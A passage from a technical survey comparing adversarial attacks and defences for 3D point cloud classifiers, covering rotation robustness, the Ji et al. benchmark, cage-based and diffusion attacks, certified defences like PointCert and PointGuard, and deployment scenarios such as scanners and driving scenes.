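ART-Point clearly improves accuracy under random rotation. The last column, accuracy under attack, is less convincing. An attacker who can choose any rotation can also choose a random one or none, so accuracy under a perfect attack could never be higher than in the other two columns. With ART-Point it is higher, so the attack must have missed rotations that cause errors, perhaps because the network had trained on the kind this attack finds. Since there are only three angles to search, a tester could try a grid of rotations, about 23,000 per object at 10° steps.

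The strongest protection against rotation may come from the architecture. Some networks use only distances and angles between points, which rotation doesn't change, and others have internal features that rotate with the object. If the final scores are exactly invariant, accuracy under the worst rotation equals clean accuracy, apart from rounding. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, a version of DGCNN built this way scored 90.2% on upright, randomly rotated and attacked objects, about one point below ART-Point's score on upright objects.

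### Which threats these guarantees match

For a chair one metre tall, ε = 0.01 allows each coordinate to be wrong by about 5 millimetres, so provable training can cover small measurement errors or an attacker who bends the surface very slightly. The usual ε = 0.05 corresponds to 25 millimetres, which is beyond the results so far. An average smoothing radius of 0.09, spread evenly over 1,024 points, corresponds to less than a millimetre per coordinate.

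None of these methods covers points that an attacker adds or deletes. Liu and colleagues note in their PointGuard work that Gaussian smoothing needs the number of points to stay the same. Their tests also showed that it does badly when a few points move a long way.

The rotation guarantees are useful when a robot meets objects in unknown poses or an attacker tilts the sensor. But they cover only the stated deformation. If an attacker rotates a chair and also shifts its points, a certificate for rotation alone no longer applies, even if each change would be harmless by itself.

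The proofs also assume that the same points rotate together. This is true when the sensor tilts in place or the software misaligns a finished scan. When a chair turns in front of a depth camera, one side disappears and another comes into view, so the new cloud is not a rotated copy of the old one and the certificate doesn't apply.

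## Comparing, choosing and combining defences

Most published results for a defence come from its own designers, who chose the attacks, the networks and the limit on the attacker. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested several defences under the same rules, with eleven attacks on eight networks.

### The benchmark and its components

In the benchmark, any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker, who may not touch the training data. One attack adds 100 points, one deletes 200 influential points, and the other nine shift points by at most 0.16 per coordinate. Ji and colleagues ran all eleven attacks on a substitute PointNet, then tested the eight networks on the attacked ModelNet40 objects.

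Ji and colleagues tested three components separately: statistical outlier removal (SOR), IF-Defense's surface reconstruction, and hybrid training. Hybrid training is adversarial training on several types of attack. It divides the training objects of each class into equal parts, attacks each part in a different way, and adds the results to the training data. They used an attack that adds 200 points, one that deletes 300, and PGD with a budget of 0.20, all looser limits than in the test.

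The table shows accuracy with each component and with all three. The row for reconstruction is the full IF-Defense, which already includes SOR.

| Defence | Published average | Eleven attacks, four networks | PointNet, PGD | PointNet, shape-invariant attack | PointNet, 200 dropped points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.06% | 62.2% | 34.32% | 31.40% | 59.64% |
| SOR | 75.19% | 72.7% | 42.10% | 63.21% | 57.86% |
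| IF-Defense | 78.40% | 76.8% | 44.89% | 68.60% | 65.19% |
| Hybrid training | 79.35% | 77.8% | 80.15% | 53.08% | 77.55% |
| All three | 83.45% | 83.2% | 76.70% | 76.26% | 80.79% |

The published averages include accuracy on unattacked objects as a twelfth result. Without it, the best combination averages 83.07%. There also seems to be a copying error, because hybrid training and IF-Defense have identical accuracies on PCT, CurveNet, RPC and GDANet under the kNN and AdvPC attacks. The second column of results therefore covers only the other four networks (PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and PointConv) and leaves out unattacked objects.

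All three components helped on average, but against different attacks. Hybrid training did best against PGD and dropped points, both of which were used in training. IF-Defense did better against the shape-invariant attack. (Ji and colleagues elsewhere list 76.26% for hybrid training under that attack, but this is the same figure as for the full combination, so it may be another error.) SOR slightly lowered accuracy when the attack had already deleted points.

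When Ji and colleagues removed one component at a time, hybrid training with SOR did almost as well as all three together, and SOR with reconstruction did worst. A defender might therefore skip the reconstruction, which takes about three seconds per object. Hybrid training takes much more computation than ordinary training, but it is done only once.

Hybrid training doesn't always beat adversarial training that uses a single attack. Jung and colleagues compared the two with a different mix of training attacks. On average, hybrid training was 4.0 points more accurate on PointNet and 4.8 on PointNet++, but 0.9 points less accurate on DGCNN.

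### What the benchmark's attackers knew

The attackers knew neither the weights of the network nor which defence was in use. Ji and colleagues say in their introduction that the attackers did not know the architecture either, but their rules allow attackers to know it. The substitute used for the results above was a PointNet, so it matched the architecture of only one of the eight networks.

Ji and colleagues argue that white-box attacks are unrealistic because owners usually keep their models private. This assumption is reasonable for some systems, but it makes the benchmark's attacks weak. Xiang and colleagues' shifting attack succeeded every time when it had access to PointNet, but in the benchmark it lowered the undefended networks' average accuracy only from 89.1% to 87.8%. The undefended PointNet kept 34.3% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.16, whereas PGD-200 with full access reduces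 it to 0.0% at less than a third of that budget.

The 83.45% therefore isn't comparable to robust accuracy under an adaptive white-box attack. An undefended network scores 67.06% in this test, so much of the 83.45% reflects how poorly the attacks transfer. The figure is also an average over eleven attacks, and a real attacker would pick the strongest. Under the most damaging one, the combination's accuracy is between 70.1% and 76.1%, depending on the network. An attack designed against all three components could lower it much further.

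### Cage-based deformation

Two attacks from 2025 show how older defences cope with larger changes of shape. Tang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack*, surround the object with a cage of triangles and move the corners of the cage instead of individual points. Each point is a weighted average of the cage's corners:

$$p_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \lambda_{i,j}\, c_j, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{m} \lambda_{i,j} = 1$$

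Suppose a corner has a weight of 0.60 for one point and 0.58 for its neighbour. If the attacker moves the corner by 0.10, the points move by 0.060 and 0.058 in the same direction. The distance between them changes by at most 0.002, so the move doesn't make either point an outlier under SOR.

The attack optimises the corners against the classifier alone and ignores the defence. Tang and colleagues report success rates on ModelNet40. Subtracting these from 100% gives the share of attacked objects that each network still classified correctly:

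| Defence | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | PointMLP | PCT | Mamba3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Simple random sampling (SRS) | 14.8% | 28.8% | 31.6% | 22.4% | 8.5% | 23.0% |
| SOR | 32.4% | 23.4% | 33.4% | 36.1% | 8.0% | 23.1% |
| DUP-Net | 48.0% | 58.3% | 27.2% | 40.3% | 14.2% | 34.4% |
| IF-Defense | 74.8% | 76.8% | 62.8% | 68.1% | 28.4% | 36.8% |

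IF-Defense does best on all six networks, but Mani-ADV, an older attack in the same comparison that stretches the object's surface, defeats it more often on five of them. With IF-Defense in place, Mani-ADV reduces accuracy to 18.6% on PointNet and 10.0% on DGCNN.

Mani-ADV's changes are much easier to see. Ten people compared five attacked versions of each of 100 objects and chose the most plausible. They picked the cage-based version 64.0% of the time and Mani-ADV's 9.3%. Tang and colleagues tuned each attack for maximum success and didn't hold them all to the same limit on how far points could move, so the accuracies they report aren't comparable with results at ε = 0.05.

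### Black-box examples from a diffusion model

*Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that makes adversarial examples without using the target network. The attack compresses an object from another class into a code, which guides a diffusion model as it alters the original object. An attack on a chair might use the code of an airplane. At each step, a distance penalty keeps the result close to the original.

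The table gives accuracy on ModelNet40, again converted from success rates. The results for PointNet and DGCNN come from one experiment and those for PointNet++ and CurveNet from another.

| Defence | PointNet | DGCNN | PointNet++ | CurveNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 4.8% | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| SRS | 9.6% | 7.6% | 15.0% | 17.7% |
| SOR | 6.9% | 5.4% | 15.3% | 13.8% |

Neither filter raises accuracy by more than five percentage points. Zhao and colleagues tested no other defences. PointConv's accuracy without a defence was 5.5% in one of their two experiments and 14.0% in the other.

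The attack's changes may be too large to count as adversarial. The reported Hausdorff distance is 0.074 for clouds scaled to a cube one unit wide. On the usual scale from −1 to 1, that is about 0.15, or three times ε = 0.05. If the figure is a squared distance, as in Zhao and colleagues' formula, the real distance is even larger. An attack that reshapes a chair with the code of an airplane should come with evidence that people still see a chair, but Zhao and colleagues report no such test.

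### The main defences side by side

Defences that turn a point cloud into an image can look more robust than they are. In *Robust 3D Point Clouds Classification based on Declarative Defenders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended the Lattice Point Classifier with simpler ways of making the image. The simplest drops one coordinate and rounds the other two to pixels. It was 91.02% accurate both with and without a one-step attack. When Li and colleagues also stored the original coordinates as pixel brightness, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time. The stored coordinates gave the attacker a usable gradient, so the simplest version's unchanged accuracy mostly shows that the gradient was blocked.

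The results in the next table are on ModelNet40, with PointNet as the classifier unless another network is named. An asterisk marks a row that can't be compared with any other row.

| Defence | Limit on the attacker | Attacker's knowledge | Clean accuracy | Robust or certified accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUP-Net | ε = 0.05 | Full | 86.3% | 0.8% | 0.3 s per object |
| Adversarial training with DeepSym | ε = 0.05 | Full | 82.7% | 33.6% | About 8 times the training |
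| Adversarial training, probably pretrained | ε = 0.05 | Full | 87.8% | 40.5% | Pretraining and adversarial training |
| The same, on DGCNN | ε = 0.05 | Class scores | 90.6% | 5.4% | Pretraining and adversarial training |
| PointDP* | ε = 0.05 | Full, but approximate gradients | 86.8% | 69.9% | Ten denoising steps, retrained classifier |
| IF-Defense* | ε = 0.1 | Classifier and SOR | 87.6% | 5.4% | 3.2 s per object |
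| APC* | Differs by attack | Classifier only | 86.6% | 84.7% (average) | 0.002 s per object |
| SOR, reconstruction and hybrid training, eight networks* | 0.16 per coordinate, 100 added or 200 dropped points | Neither network nor defence | 87.5% | 83.1% (average) | Reconstruction and hybrid training |
| Projection to an image* | One step of 0.1 | Full, but blocked gradient | 91.0% | 91.0% | An image network |
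| PointGuard* | 30 of 2,048 points modified | Any | At least 73.4% | 69.7% certified | 10,000 small classifications |
| PointCert* | 50 of 10,000 points changed | Any | At least 79% | 79% certified | Up to 0.51 s per object |
| Provable training* | ε = 0.01 | Any | 77.4% | About 73% certified | Slow proofs, no delay in use |
| Gaussian smoothing, 256 points* | Total movement of 0.10 | Any | At least 77.3% | 77.3% certified | 1,000 noisy copies |

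The "at least" figures follow from the certificates, because an object with a certified correct label also has the correct label when nobody attacks it.

The four rows without an asterisk use the same limit but different attacks, so only large gaps between them mean much. Adversarial training clearly protects PointNet better than DUP-Net does, and DGCNN, the most accurate network on clean objects, is a poor choice if the attacker can use class scores.

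The image projection and APC have the highest and second-highest accuracies in the table because the attacks in their tests had no useful gradient through the defence. PointDP's 69.9% is also doubtful, since another group got only 38.9% when they re-ran it with PointNet++.

### A scanner that faces a few inserted points

Suppose a system uses a depth scanner to sort objects on a conveyor belt. The scanner captures 10,000 points per object, and an attacker can insert up to 20 more anywhere in each scan. A guarantee that only covers points moving a limited distance doesn't help here, so the defender needs one that covers the insertion of up to 20 points.

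PointCert with 400 groups fits this case. Each added point can change one group's vote, so the winning label needs a lead of at least 40 votes. But a depth scanner usually records one point per line of sight, so a stray object in front of a chair replaces points on the chair instead of adding new ones. Each replacement counts as a modified point, which can change two groups' votes, so the required lead rises to 80 votes.

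A sparser scanner changes the choice of defence. With 1,024 points and about 25 points per group, PointCert has only 41 groups. Twenty added points could change 20 of them, so the label would need a lead of about 40 votes out of 41. PointGuard, with 16 points per subset, needs a lead of 0.36 against 20 added points and 0.54 against 20 modified ones. Many objects would reach those leads, but each object requires classifying 10,000 subsets.

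The scanner can also use the certificate to decide when an object needs a second check. The certificate is computed for the scan the scanner receives, which may already contain the attacker's points. If the attacker can make at most 20 changes and the certificate covers 20, the original scan would have received the same label, though that label could still be wrong. If the vote is too close to certify 20 changes, the scanner can take another scan or pass the object to a person.

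If the attacker can place a small solid object in view, the limit of 20 no longer holds, and the defender would do better to keep people away from the belt.

### A service that accepts uploaded clouds

Suppose a website accepts 3D scans and uses a classifier to block certain objects. An uploader can move every point before sending the file, so PointGuard's and PointCert's certificates give no guarantee. The website can't rely on a small ε either, because the uploader can bend the object as much as they like, provided it remains useful to them.

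Keeping the classifier secret gives only partial protection. Cage-based examples that Tang and colleagues made on PointNet also fooled DGCNN on 68.6% of objects, PointNet++ on 66.0% and PointMLP on 20.5%. Limiting uploads would slow an attacker who learns from the classifier's answers, but an attacker who prepares examples on another network needs only one upload.

If very small movements are the main concern, provable training guarantees about 73% accuracy at ε = 0.01 but lowers clean accuracy by about eight points. For larger movements, the best-supported choice is a PointNet with pretraining and adversarial training. Its measured accuracy at ε = 0.05 is 40.5%, so at least 59.5% of attacked objects would get a wrong label. The service could add cage-based examples to the training data, but nobody seems to have tested how well this works.

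Putting a fast purifier such as APC in front of the classifier would probably stop many uploaders who copy a published attack. The service should run its own attacks on the complete pipeline before relying on any gain. At these accuracies, it would do better to use the label to decide which uploads a person checks first than to approve uploads automatically.

### Do the gains add up?

In Ji and colleagues' benchmark, IF-Defense and hybrid training protected many of the same objects from misclassification. On the four networks without the copying error, IF-Defense raised average accuracy by 14.6 points and hybrid training by 15.6. Combining them raised it by 21.0 points, less than the 30.2-point sum of their separate gains. Against PGD on PointNet, the combination was 3.5 points less accurate than hybrid training alone.

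Jung and colleagues measured how much SOR contributes to other defences. Their averages on ModelNet40 cover eleven attacks on PointNet:

| Defence | Without SOR | With SOR |
|---|---|---|
| DUP-Net | 55.3% | 72.3% |
| IF-Defense | 77.9% | 80.6% |
| APC | 83.9% | 84.7% |
| Adversarial training | 76.1% | 78.5% |
| Hybrid training | 80.1% | 80.9% |

SOR adds 17 percentage points to DUP-Net but less than one to APC or hybrid training. On scanned objects from ScanObjectNN, it makes almost no difference to adversarial training (72.9% without and 72.8% with it) but adds 2.6 points to hybrid training.

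These attackers ignored SOR. An attacker who accounts for the whole pipeline may remove the gain entirely, as happened with DUP-Net, which itself combines two defences. Adding a filter to an adversarially trained network can also be misleading, because the filter blocks gradients and makes the network harder to test. The defender should first measure robust accuracy without the filter, then attack the complete system.

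Filters can also invalidate a certificate. SOR's cutoff depends on every point in the cloud, so one inserted point can change which other points it deletes. If SOR runs before PointCert divides the cloud, that point may affect many groups, and the proof no longer holds. The defender can avoid this by running the filter separately on each group, as PointCert does with its completion network. The same applies to a purifier, although most purifiers would need retraining to handle groups of 25 points.

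Adversarial training is easier to combine with a vote, because the proofs hold for any classifier. Training on small, adversarially perturbed subsets of points might make the votes less sensitive to small movements of every point. The certificate doesn't cover such movements, so this extra robustness would be unproven, and the training could also make the vote less accurate.

### From single objects to driving scenes

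Zhao and colleagues tested their attack only on single objects, though they conclude that it compromises an automated driving system. In a driving scene, the software first has to find each object among the road, buildings and other traffic. An attacker can make it miss a car or detect one that isn't there. A classifier's accuracy on objects already separated from the scene doesn't measure either failure, and a certificate for the label doesn't cover the step that selects the points.

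Distant objects are another problem, because the number of laser returns from an object falls roughly with the square of its distance. A car that returns 1,000 points at 10 metres returns about 40 at 50 metres. PointCert could form only one or two groups of 25 points from those 40. With PointGuard and 16 points per subset, one modified point affects 40% of the subsets, so the label needs a lead of 0.8. Two modified points affect 65% of the subsets, so no lead is large enough.

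Cleaning methods can work poorly on clouds unlike those they were designed for. SOR is designed for fairly even spacing, but in a driving scene the spacing grows with distance, so a single cutoff for the whole scene would tend to delete distant objects. IF-Defense is trained on complete computer-drawn shapes, and in Jung and colleagues' tests on ScanObjectNN, it lowered PointNet's accuracy on unattacked scans from 80.4% to 43.3%.

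ScanObjectNN also has harder versions, which give some idea of how the defences perform when objects are cut out less tidily. With APC, PointNet averaged 76.1% under seven attacks when the scans contained only the object, 75.2% when they included some background, and 68.3% on the hardest version, where the cut-outs are also badly placed. With adversarial training, the averages were 72.9%, 71.3% and 64.8%. Part of this drop comes from the harder task, and even in the hardest version, each scan shows an indoor object that someone has roughly located in advance.
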